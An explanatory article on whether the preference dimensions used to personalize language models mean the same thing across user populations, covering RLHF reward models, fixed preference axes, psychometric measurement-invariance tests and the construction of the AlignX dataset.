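# Do psychological preference dimensions mean the same thing across user populations?

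## Preference axes, trait scores and the question of shared meaning

Personalizing a language model such as ChatGPT means adapting its responses to the person using it. Many methods describe each user by their position on a list of named dimensions, such as agreeableness, need for autonomy, concern for truthfulness and liking for concise answers. These dimensions are called preference axes, and a user's positions on all of them make up a user profile. Designers often draw up the list once and apply it to users of every country and language.

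That practice assumes that equal scores stand for equal amounts of the same attribute in different groups of people. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance and have learned to test their own questionnaires for it. Where it fails, two users can have identical profiles but want quite different things, and a system that works only from the profiles will treat them alike.

### From one reward model to many users

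After its first round of training, a language model can do little more than continue a text. For example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then continues with text about governors, legislation and the calendar (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers turn such a model into an assistant in several stages, and they bring in people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

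RLHF has three basic steps. Developers first train the model on questions with good answers, so that it follows instructions. Next they ask people to compare responses to the same request, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a single number for any response. Finally they have the language model write many responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early version, in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and in Lambert's account it mostly governs style and other qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define.

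The step from comparisons to numbers usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal rewards each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and an option whose reward is one point higher has a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for the person who made the choice.

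Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, because of that omission, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

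Suppose, for example, that 80% of customers gain one unit of benefit from the other content, while 20% gain ten units from hearing about the grant. The grant information gives more benefit on average, since 0.2 × 10 exceeds 0.8 × 1. But the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

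In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied how much users differ, with 15,000 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four to express different values. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one response might appeal to faith and another offer secular comfort. The researchers scored each choice 1, 0.5 or 0 according to where it fell between two opposed values, and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, people spread widely around a balanced middle. The responses of 21 language models clustered in one corner, and in English they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Because the contrasts were built into the responses, the spread shows what people choose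 when they have a real alternative, which ordinary preference data often doesn't offer.

One remedy is to make the user an input to the reward function. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the personalized reward as r(x, y, u), the value of response y to request x for user u. They say the main obstacle is that one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn much from. The results then depend heavily on how the system represents u.

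### Ways to describe a user

The most direct option is the user's raw history. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a prompt template that tells a model to look through a person's past posts for preferences, interests and communication style before it answers a new question. A written description is more compact. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) explains that users can write custom instructions describing the tone, level of detail and focus they want. Developers can also use such text in training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a reward model scores responses using a written persona, so responses with statistics and concrete evidence score higher for a user who has shown a liking for them.

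Fixed axes replace the text with numbers. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, set out the standard form. A user's stance on each of D dimensions is a number p between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly in favour). Each response receives a rating r on the same dimensions, and this rating is the same for all users. The value of the response to the user is the sum of the products:

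R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p_D r_D

The lists can be long. AlignX, a dataset in their survey, has 90 dimensions that cover human needs, values and interests.

Designers can also estimate the axes themselves from users' choices, together with each user's weights. These learned axes come without names. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that naming them would not solve: one can mix the estimated axes into new ones and adjust the users' weights to match without changing the predictions, so no single axis has a settled meaning. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) raises a similar problem with earlier methods, which improved predictions but left open what their components represented.

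### What fixed axes offer, and where their meaning comes from

Fixed axes still have advantages. A designer or user can read a profile, change one number and roughly predict the effect. The formula also gives a value for responses the user has never seen. Most importantly, a short list of weights takes far less data to estimate than a whole reward model. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to reduce the data needed, which is to sort users into a few personas, but this treats everyone within a persona alike.

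*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to about 40 attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To rate how emotional a response is, it takes the log probability that a small language model assigns to the response after the instruction "You are an emotional AI assistant" and subtracts the log probability after "You are an AI assistant". A user's weight on an attribute depends on how much higher the user's preferred responses score on it than the rejected ones. Because this is simple arithmetic, a few dozen comparisons suffice. In tests where GPT-4 played user personas, Drift did better with 50 examples than a conventional reward model did with 500.

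The profiles are easy to read. One real user, who said they used language models only for learning languages, scored 1.46 on "concise" and −1.19 on "old-fashioned". But the "concise" score measures how a small language model's probabilities shift when someone adds an English adjective to its instructions, and the user might not recognize that as conciseness. Kim and colleagues concede that the technique may fail to capture some attributes accurately.

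Commercial products have simpler axes. OpenAI lists a default style for ChatGPT and six alternative "personalities" (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), which change how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes other settings that let a user choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Komando (2026) reports in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that these settings have been in ChatGPT since December 2025.

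The documentation specifies that lowering warmth should not change a response's length or completeness, so that "less warm" does not come to mean "shorter". It illustrates each direction with sample answers to a question about job interviews. Users also choose the setting themselves, see the result, and can change it back. Much of this protection against misinterpretation is lost when a system infers the user's position from a questionnaire or past behaviour.

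### Traits and preferences

Psychological measurement infers a position from indirect evidence, and its vocabulary is useful here. A construct is an attribute, such as extraversion, that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from answers or behaviour. An item is one question or rating used as evidence about the construct, such as "I am the life of the party", answered on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". Researchers normally combine several items because any single answer also reflects wording, mood and chance.

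A trait is what a person is like, while a preference, in personalization, is what a person wants from a response. Inferring a preference from a trait may sometimes be right, but the definition of a trait does not justify it. A talkative person may enjoy a chatty assistant, or may want a quiet one that lets them talk. An anxious person may look for reassurance, or may find it alarming and ask for the bare facts.

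The case for using traits anyway is mostly practical. A new user has made no choices yet, and a short questionnaire is quicker than dozens of comparisons. Asking people directly for their preferences is also difficult because, as Kim and colleagues point out, most users struggle to put complex preferences into words. These are good reasons to try trait scores, but only data can settle whether they work. Researchers would have to measure the trait, have the same people choose between responses, and check whether the trait improves predictions of choices that weren't used to fit the model. Kim and colleagues say the relation between their own system's attributes and real users' characteristics still needs study.

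Preferences can also change with context. Guan and colleagues note that a person may want professional responses in a technical discussion and empathetic ones in casual conversation, although most existing studies treat preferences as constant. Psychologists value trait scores in large part because they are meant to be stable, but a system that uses a trait score as a preference would apply it the same way in both conversations.

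### Two users who prefer direct communication

Suppose that Ana and Ben live in different countries and both agree strongly with the statement "I prefer direct communication". A system places both at 0.9 on an axis for directness. Ana means that she wants to hear what is wrong with her work, without softening. Ben means that he wants no preamble or padding, though he would like criticism put tactfully. This example isn't a claim about any nation, but the ambiguity occurs in practice. OpenAI describes its Candid personality as "direct and encouraging", with honest feedback, and its Efficient personality as giving "direct answers without extra words".

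Ana and Ben now both ask for comments on a job application letter. The possible responses are five paragraphs of blunt criticism or two gentle sentences. If the designers understand directness as frankness, they might rate the long response 0.8 and the short one 0.2. Multiplied by each user's weight of 0.9, these ratings become 0.72 and 0.18, so both users receive the long response, which suits only Ana. The formula would pick the short response for Ben only if his weight were negative, but he has honestly said that he likes directness. Rating responses by brevity instead would give both users the short response, which suits only Ben. The designers could split the axis in two, but the users' identical scores give them no reason to suspect a problem.

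Two neighbours could misunderstand each other in the same way. The misunderstanding becomes a population-level problem when one sense of the word is most common in one country and another sense is most common elsewhere, or when a translator has to choose between them. The errors then repeatedly affect the same group of users instead of being scattered.

Someone who defends a directness axis for users everywhere may be making any of three claims, each of which calls for its own evidence:

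1. The axis exists in a population. People there who want frank criticism also tend to want short answers and plain refusals, so that it makes sense to speak of one attribute. To find out, researchers need several items and many respondents from that population. If the answers about frankness and the answers about brevity go separate ways in Ben's country, there is no single directness axis there on which to place him.

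2. Scores on the axis are comparable between populations. A 0.9 in one country indicates the same standing as a 0.9 in another. This can fail even where the axis exists in both, for instance because people in one country agree more readily with any statement at all, which raises their scores without any greater wish for directness. Psychologists check it by degrees, in the successive tests of measurement invariance.

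3. The axis predicts which responses people choose. Ana may value frankness in her friends and still pick the gentler answer from a machine, in which case a perfectly comparable score would be useless for personalization.

Scores can also predict choices well in every country without being comparable across countries, for example when a developer fits a separate equation for each one. The weighted sum in Guan and colleagues' survey does not allow for this, because a given score has the same effect for every user.

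Tests of prediction also need a strong baseline. Kim and colleagues tested Drift on six real users from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that participants in 75 countries had with language models. Drift predicted their choices from 40 examples each, while conventional reward models trained on equally little data did hardly better than chance. This result is useful when data is scarce, but it doesn't show whether Drift captured individual taste or taste that nearly everyone shares. Eldagla and colleagues separated the two for learned axes by comparing predictions with and without the individual part of each user's weights. In English-language data from 200 people in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' collection, removing the individual part changed accuracy on new choices by less than 0.1 percentage points.

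## How measurement invariance is tested

A score of 0.9 may not represent the same wish in Ana's country as in Ben's, because people in the two places may turn a wish into an answer differently. Psychologists use a factor model to describe how people turn wishes into answers. A factor is a statistical dimension that represents the construct and explains why answers to several items vary together. To test measurement invariance, researchers fit the model to several groups and check whether its parameters are the same in all of them.

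Vandenberg and Lance (2000), in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature*, called measurement invariance tests a logical prerequisite for comparing groups and noted that organizational researchers rarely ran them. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, report that routine testing has since become considerably more common, though some researchers dispute that comparisons require it.

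### The factor model

For item i in group g, the model is

x_ig = τ_ig + λ_ig η + ε

Here x is the answer a person gives, such as 4 on a five-point scale, and η (eta) is the person's standing on the construct. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer for someone at η = 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) includes everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word, a bad morning, or a taste that is relevant only to this item. The subscripts on τ and λ indicate that their values can differ for each item in each group.

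η has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. They might set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in one group, then put the other groups on the same scale using items they assume work the same way in every group.

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, used a more general definition that does not depend on this particular model. Answers are measurement invariant if

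F(x | η, v) = F(x | η)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers and v is the person's group. In words, once you know where someone stands on the construct, learning their country tells you nothing more about how they will answer. Groups can still differ in η itself. People in one country may really want more warmth than people in another, and an invariant scale is what would let a researcher find that out.

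### A threshold for warm replies

Suppose a product asks users to rate their agreement with "I want an assistant to be warm" from 1 to 5, and gives warm replies to everyone who scores above 3.5. For now, each user's score is their expected answer, which can be a fraction, so there is no random error. The table compares three groups in which the wish for warmth follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

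| Group | τ | λ | Score at η = 0 | Score at η = 1 | η needed to reach 3.5 | Share of users above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 31% |
| B | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | −0.1 | 54% |
| C | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.25 | 11% |

A user at η = 0 in group A scores 3.0 and gets ordinary replies. A user at η = 0 in group B scores 3.6 and gets warm ones, perhaps because the translator picked a milder word for "warm", or because people there agree more readily with statements in general. In group C, a user at η = 1, who wants a good deal of warmth, scores only 3.4 and just misses the threshold for warm replies. A user at η = 1 in group A scores 4.0.

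Groups A and C have the same average score, so a developer who compared only averages would see nothing wrong with C. The developer would notice B's higher average, but it would seem to show that B's users like warmth more. The tests need several items because one item isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in steps, and at each step they force one more kind of parameter to be equal.

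Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Researchers specify which items go with which factor, let every loading and intercept differ between groups, and test whether the model fits. They also check that the loadings are large enough, often above 0.3 or 0.4 for standardized loadings (those expressed in standard deviations). Passing both checks shows that the groups have similar factors, but *Metric Invariance in Exploratory Graph Analysis* (2024) points out that these need not be equivalent. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, configural invariance alone doesn't permit any meaningful comparison between groups.

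When configural invariance fails, items group into different factors in different populations. For instance, questions about frankness and brevity might form one factor in one country and two in another. Either the groups have different constructs, or the same construct appears in different items. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* concludes that scale scores are not comparable in either case.

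Fitting one model to everyone's pooled data is no substitute for comparing groups, because it can produce a factor that reflects a difference between the groups. Meredith showed this with twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. A three-factor model fit well when some individual tests were allowed to have sex differences of their own. When he ignored sex and combined the data, he needed a fourth factor to get a good fit. That factor represented the difference between women and men, and it was essentially uninterpretable to anyone who did not know this. Similarly, a developer who looks for preference axes in the combined data of many countries could find a "taste" that represents a difference between countries.

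Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal across groups, so a one-point difference on an item corresponds to the same difference in η in every group. Researchers can then compare how constructs relate to other things, for example whether the wish for warmth rises by the same amount with each decade of age. Metric invariance fails for group C, where one point on the item corresponds to two and a half units of η, compared with one unit in group A.

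Loadings can differ between groups even when the question means the same thing to both. Meredith described a case where the true relation between construct and answer is the same S-shaped curve for everyone, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If one group comes mostly from the middle and another mostly from the top, a straight line fits each group fairly well, but the second group's line is flatter. Configural invariance then holds, but metric invariance fails.

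Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. It is the level that allows researchers to compare group averages, for a reason that follows directly from the model. If α is the average of η in a group, the average answer to an item there is

τ + λα

If two groups have the same item intercept (τ) and loading (λ), their average answers can differ only through the latent mean (α). Groups A and B don't meet this condition. Group B's average answer is 0.6 higher than group A's entirely because its intercept is higher.

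Strict invariance also requires error variances to be equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues say most applied studies skip this step because comparisons of averages and relationships don't require it. But Meredith considered it essential for people who use tests to select individuals. He called a selection fair if everyone with the same true standing has the same chance of being chosen, whatever their group. Unequal error variances make those chances differ between groups.

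Suppose single answers in group A scatter around the expected answer with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a group D has the same intercept and loading but a standard deviation of 1. A user at η = 0 has an expected answer of 3.0 in both groups, but will answer above 3.5 by chance about 16% of the time in A and 31% of the time in D. Users at η = 1 fall below 3.5 at the same two rates. A product that sorts users one at a time is more like Meredith's admissions office than a survey of national averages, so there is less reason to skip this step.

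### Comparing nested models

Two models are nested if one is the other with extra restrictions. The metric model is the configural model with loadings set equal across groups, and the scalar model is the metric model with intercepts also set equal. Adding a restriction can't improve the fit, so researchers look at how much it worsens the fit.

The oldest measure is chi-square (χ²), which grows with the gap between the averages and covariances in the data and those the model implies. Each independent restriction adds one degree of freedom to the model. If the restrictions are true, chi-square should increase by about as much as the degrees of freedom, apart from chance variation. A much larger increase is evidence against the restrictions.

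The trouble is that chi-square also grows in proportion to the number of respondents. Any two real populations differ at least slightly, and with enough people the test will reject equality over differences too small to matter. Researchers therefore use other indexes alongside it. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

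CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

where df is the degrees of freedom. A value of 1 means the model fits as well as one could expect. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is, in its simplest form, the square root of (χ² − df) / (df × N), where N is the number of respondents. It estimates misfit per degree of freedom, and lower is better.

A study of number skills and health behaviour, *Numeracy and COVID-19*, shows how the measures can disagree when researchers compare countries:

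| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 147.9 | 72 | 0.993 | 0.039 |
| Metric | 176.4 | 84 | 0.992 | 0.040 |
| Scalar | 293.8 | 96 | 0.983 | 0.055 |

Constraining the loadings to be equal added 12 degrees of freedom and raised chi-square by 28.5. This loss of fit was statistically significant, so a researcher who relied on chi-square would have rejected metric invariance. But CFI fell by only 0.001, which is practically no change. Constraining the intercepts to be equal as well worsened fit more, raising chi-square by another 117 for 12 more degrees of freedom.

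More often, loadings pass and intercepts fail the same test. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compared Black and White respondents in four American surveys. Constraining the loadings to be equal never raised chi-square significantly. The next step was to constrain the thresholds, the points at which people move from one answer category to the next, which replace intercepts when there are only a few categories. This raised chi-square by 38.5 for 5 degrees of freedom in one survey, by 25.0 for 3 in another and by 22.1 for 7 in a third. The fourth survey passed, with an increase of 4.1 for 3, although the paper's summary treats scalar invariance as unsupported in all four.

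With results like these, a researcher could still study what authoritarianism is related to in each group, but would need to correct for the items that differ before saying which group is more authoritarian.

### How far to trust the cut-offs

The usual rule is that a further level of invariance holds if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.01. The rule comes from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), who simulated data for two groups, added invariance restrictions, and measured how much each of 20 fit indexes changed. They recommended using the change in CFI and in two less familiar indexes because these changes did not depend on sample size or model complexity.

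In *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, Chen (2007) ran two more sets of simulations with unequal loadings, intercepts or error variances. Researchers who follow Chen commonly combine the CFI rule with a limit of 0.015 on the rise in RMSEA. In the numeracy study, the scalar step lowered CFI by 0.009, which passes the CFI rule, and raised RMSEA by 0.015, which is exactly the limit.

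Other simulations led to quite different limits. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy used simulated data that they knew to be non-invariant and proposed a limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI. Some researchers relax the rule when they compare many countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allowed a change of up to 0.02, ten times that limit, when testing for equal loadings, but kept 0.01 for equal intercepts.

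The choice of cutoff can decide whether a scale passes. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) tested a scale of digital media and information literacy in the United States and Singapore. CFI fell by 0.0032 when the researchers made the loadings equal and by 0.0079 when they also made the intercepts equal. They concluded that the scale has scalar invariance, which is correct by the usual rule. Under the stricter limit of 0.002, the scale would have failed when the loadings were made equal.

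These indexes may also not suit the scalar step, which matters most for comparing scores. Fan and Sivo noted in *Using Goodness-of-Fit Indexes in Assessing Mean Structure Invariance* that statisticians designed the indexes to judge how well a model reproduces covariances, and that it was unclear how they would behave when applied to averages.

The fit indexes also measure the fit of the whole model. Chen found that the change in fit depends on how many items differ and in what pattern, so the same drop in CFI can reflect different problems. One badly translated item in a long questionnaire may barely change the overall fit. Braeken and van Laar (2026), in *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a Set of Items*, object that the standard procedure gives a yes or no for the scale but no interpretable measure of how far off each item is, and they propose one. Such a measure would be more useful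 for the warmth product, because it would help show whether a difference of 0.6 in one intercept is large enough to push people over 3.5.

Invariance tests also depend on the configural model being correct. Hayduk (2016) argued in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that factor analysts have traditionally failed to test it properly, and that a large number of deficient assessments have accumulated as a result. If the items do not form the proposed factor in any country, finding that their loadings are equal is of little use. Cut-offs still have some value, but a pass at 0.0079 deserves less confidence than the word "invariant" suggests.

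### Finding the items that differ

When a step fails, researchers look for the items responsible. An item shows differential item functioning if people at the same level of the construct answer it differently because of their group. The difference is uniform in group B, where it is the same at every level of η, and non-uniform in group C, where it grows as η moves away from zero.

One way to find uniform differences is to model both an indirect and a direct effect of group membership on answers. The indirect effect acts through the construct. For example, people in group B may want more warmth, and so agree more with every warmth item. The direct effect acts on an individual item. If it remains after the model accounts for the difference in the construct, that item functions differently across groups. The standard form of this analysis assumes equal loadings, so it would detect the uniform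 difference in group B but could miss the loading difference in group C. Leitgöb and colleagues describe an extension that can detect both by letting the effect of group vary with η.

Differential functioning is often a sign that an item measures something besides the intended trait. Suppose a warmth scale includes "I like it when an assistant uses emojis". The answers reflect both a wish for warmth and a taste for emojis. If respondents in two countries want equal warmth but those in one like emojis more, the item will look biased, and in a sense it is, even though everyone understood it. Meredith argued that group differences in such relatively unimportant factors will show up as item bias.

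Researchers can still compare groups when some items function differently across them. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) showed this in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, using mood ratings collected in Minnesota and China to place people from both on one dimension. This approach, called partial invariance, holds most loadings and intercepts equal across groups, which puts the groups on a common scale, and estimates the few that differ separately for each group.

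Suppose a survey has four warmth items, all with loadings of 1. Group A averages 3.0 on every item, while group B averages 3.6 on the first and 3.0 on the other three. A plain average over the items puts B ahead by 0.15. A partial invariance model that gives the first item its own intercept in group B estimates that the groups do not differ in warmth, which is correct if the other three items work the same way in both groups. This correction applies only to scores from the fitted model, so a product that still averages the raw answers will still put B ahead by 0.15.

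Two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare group averages, according to an influential proposal reviewed by Leitgöb and colleagues. Some studies found this insufficient, while a large simulation in 2019 found that partial invariance works well under various conditions. The four items show a problem with this minimum. Suppose the averages in group B are 3.6, 3.6, 3.0 and 3.0. If the last two items are treated as invariant, the groups are equal, but if the first two are, B wants more warmth by 0.6. Both models fit equally well, and both have two invariant items. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data, such as a bilingual reader's opinion of the translation.

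### The alignment method

Partial invariance becomes laborious with many groups. Fifty countries and ten items mean 500 loadings and 500 intercepts, and a researcher who frees them one by one has to make many judgment calls. Full invariance is seldom an alternative because, according to *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, the tests usually fail when there are many groups.

In *IRT studies of many groups*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) apply an alternative they had introduced shortly before, the alignment method. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. The averages and variances of η are arbitrary in that model because, for example, raising a group's average wish for warmth and lowering its intercepts to match leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The method chooses the averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts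 as similar as possible across groups. This choice does not change the predictions, so the fit remains that of the configural model.

The important detail is how it adds up the remaining differences. The penalty for each is roughly the square root of its size, so one large difference costs less than several small ones. Take the four items again, with group B's averages at 3.6, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.0:

- If B's average wish for warmth equals A's, the intercepts differ by 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. The penalty is √0.6 ≈ 0.77.
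- If B's average is higher by 0.15, the intercepts differ by 0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. The penalty is √0.45 + 3 × √0.15 ≈ 1.83.

The first solution has the lower total, so it is chosen, and it attributes the non-invariance to the one odd item. Squaring the differences instead of taking their roots would have favoured the second solution (0.27 against 0.36), which spreads the non-invariance over all four items.

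Alignment therefore treats the difference shared by most items as the real difference between groups. If a translator had spoiled three of the four items, so that the averages were 3.0, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.6, the penalty would be smallest when estimating that B wants 0.6 more warmth, and the only sound item would look faulty.

Leitgöb and colleagues' rule of thumb is that alignment should work when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ and the differences are spread across the groups. They add that it can succeed even when half the parameters differ, because success depends mainly on whether the true model is also the simplest description of the data. Muthén and Asparouhov recommend using simulated data to check whether alignment works, and demonstrate this on knowledge questions from two multi-country surveys.

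A related approach assumes that nearly all parameters differ slightly and uses Bayesian statistics to pull the differences toward zero. It works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When the differences are large or systematic, it can distort the estimates, because it also pulls a truly deviant item toward the average and pushes sound items away from their correct values. Both approaches can struggle if countries fall into clusters, for instance by region or religion, that each have their own set of parameters. Most countries may then agree with each other while a whole region answers differently.

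### The congruence coefficient

Personality researchers often use a simpler measure to compare factors between countries. They extract the factors separately in each place and ask how alike the loadings are. For one factor with loadings a_i in the first group and b_i in the second, the congruence coefficient is

φ = Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² × Σ b_i²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient equals 1 when a factor's loadings in one group are a positive multiple of its loadings in the other, and 0 when the products of the paired loadings sum to zero. Researchers commonly take values above about 0.90 or 0.95 as a sign that the factor is the same in both groups.

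Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in group A. The table compares them with three possible results elsewhere.

| Loadings in the other group | Σ a_i b_i | Σ b_i² | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.435 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 0.94 |

For the second row, Σ a_i² is 1.74, so φ = 1.54 / √(1.74 × 1.50) ≈ 0.95.

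In the first row, every loading is half as large in one group as in the other, yet the coefficient is still perfect. In the second, the last item barely measures the factor in one group. In the third, the order of the loadings is reversed, so the best indicator in one group is the weakest in the other. The coefficient is still 0.94 because the formula gives high values when all loadings are positive and of similar size. It is more informative when the analysis includes many items that should have loadings near zero on the factor, because any of them that loads unexpectedly in one group then lowers it.

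High congruence is good evidence that a similar factor exists in both groups, which is roughly configural invariance. It doesn't establish equal loadings (metric invariance), and its calculation doesn't include intercepts. On a longer scale, groups A and B in the warmth example could have a congruence coefficient of exactly 1 and still differ by 0.6 on every item.

### Bias that every item shares

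Even the full sequence of tests can't detect that last possibility. If all four warmth items have intercepts of 3.6 in group B, the average answer to each is 3.6. A model with intercepts of 3.0 and a higher average wish for warmth (α = 0.6) predicts the same averages. The test of scalar invariance would pass without any loss of fit, and researchers would report the shift in intercepts as a real difference between the countries.

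Loadings have the same weakness. The covariance between two items is the product of their loadings and the variance of η. If all loadings in group C are 0.4 and the variance is 1, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. Loadings of 1 and a variance of 0.16 give the same covariance. A researcher who used the second set of values would conclude that members of group C hardly differ in their wish for warmth, when they differ as much as anyone but use a narrower part of the answer scale.

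The bias goes undetected only when it shifts the items in proportion to their loadings, and a careful questionnaire can make that less likely. Suppose one of the four items is "I would rather an assistant kept its distance", which has a negative loading. People who tend to agree with any statement will agree more with this one, whereas people who want warmth will agree less. The conflict appears as an unequal intercept for that item. If all four items praised warmth, both tendencies would raise agreement, and the test could miss the bias.

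Equal parameters also don't prove that the items mean the same thing in both populations. Suppose people in Ana's country take "direct" to mean frank, people in Ben's take it to mean brief, and both groups answer four items containing the word. If each group reads the word consistently, the items could be equally correlated in both and have the same averages. They would then pass every test, because the tests compare only the patterns in people's answers, and those would match.

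Researchers can only find out what respondents had in mind by asking them. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews before a survey and web probing during it. In both, respondents explain in their own words what a term meant to them or why they chose an answer. These methods are slower than fitting a model and their results are harder to summarize, but an afternoon of questioning could be enough to reveal the difference between Ana and Ben.

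Passing the test also shows invariance only between the groups that researchers compared. Meredith noted that answers can be invariant between women and men but not between groups formed by dividing each sex by age. A scale that is invariant between two countries may therefore not be invariant between younger and older people within them.

### Measurement and prediction

Psychologists say a scale has predictive invariance when the same equation turns scores into expected choices in every group. Meredith pointed out that strict measurement invariance does not imply predictive invariance, and that the two generally conflict when the groups differ.

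The reason is that scores contain error. Suppose a warmth scale works the same way in two countries, the average score is 3 in the first and 4 in the second, and half of the variation in scores within each country is error. Someone who scores 4 in the first country is above average, probably partly because of error, so the best estimate of their true score is 3.5, halfway back to the average. In the second country, 4 is the average, so the best estimate for someone who scores 4 is 4.

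Even if people's choices depend on their true wish for warmth in the same way in both countries, users with identical scores will choose warm responses at different rates because the scores contain measurement error. A single equation fitted to both countries would predict too many warm choices in the first and too few in the second. A measure with less error would shrink the gap, and a developer could also correct for it by using each country's average. Psychologists built the invariance tests for questionnaire answers, so testing whether an axis works the same way in choices between responses requires data on those choices.

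## AlignX and its ninety preference dimensions

AlignX is a dataset of 1.3 million examples for training language models to personalize their responses. It uses the same 90 axes for every user. Li, Guan and colleagues introduced the dataset in a preprint, *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (2025). In a later paper with the same title (2026), they say they hope such training will improve satisfaction "across different cultural backgrounds". They document each step of the dataset's construction, so readers can check what a position on an axis represents.

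### Where the axes come from

| Source | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality traits | 5 | agreeableness, neuroticism |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 16 | saving, physical safety, recognition from others |
| Murray's system of needs | 17 | autonomy, deference, abasement |
| Datasets for aligning language models | 7 | concern for truthfulness, concern for helpfulness |
| Tags on content platforms | 43 | parenting, anime, weddings |
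| Demographic categories | 2 | age group, gender |

The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Abraham Maslow arranged human needs in levels, from food and safety up to esteem and beauty. Li and colleagues turned these levels into more concrete matters such as sleep and investment. Henry Murray's needs include abasement (accepting blame and punishment) and succorance (wanting to be cared for). Li and colleagues modelled the tags on those of sites such as X, Facebook and the Chinese platforms Zhihu and REDnote.

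Each axis takes one of three values. "Positive" means the user prefers responses with more of the attribute, "negative" means less, and "neutral" means no clear preference. Age group and gender work the same way, so a profile can be positive or negative on gender.

### From Reddit comments to preference pairs

About 93% of AlignX's examples come from a Reddit dataset that Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) released with *ComPO*. That dataset contains questions and comments from 187 Reddit forums, and more than half of its training pairs come from 37 forums about gender and sexuality. Kumar and colleagues kept only English text and discarded posters' and commenters' identifiers. The other 7% of AlignX comes from three existing datasets about safety, helpfulness and similar qualities.

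Li and colleagues turn a Reddit post and its comments into a preference in five steps:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the post and a single comment. For each axis it answers a question such as whether the comment suggests that its writer is high or low in extraversion. It may also answer that the comment alone cannot show this.
2. The 90 answers become a list of 270 zeros and ones, three for each axis, with a one marking the chosen answer.
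3. A clustering algorithm sorts the comments on the post into three groups with similar lists.
4. The program picks two groups at random and one comment at random from each. It designates one comment as preferred and the other as less preferred.
5. It compares the two comments' labels. If the preferred comment has the higher level of extraversion, the preference is positive on extraversion. If it has the lower level, the preference is negative, and if the levels are equal, it is neutral.

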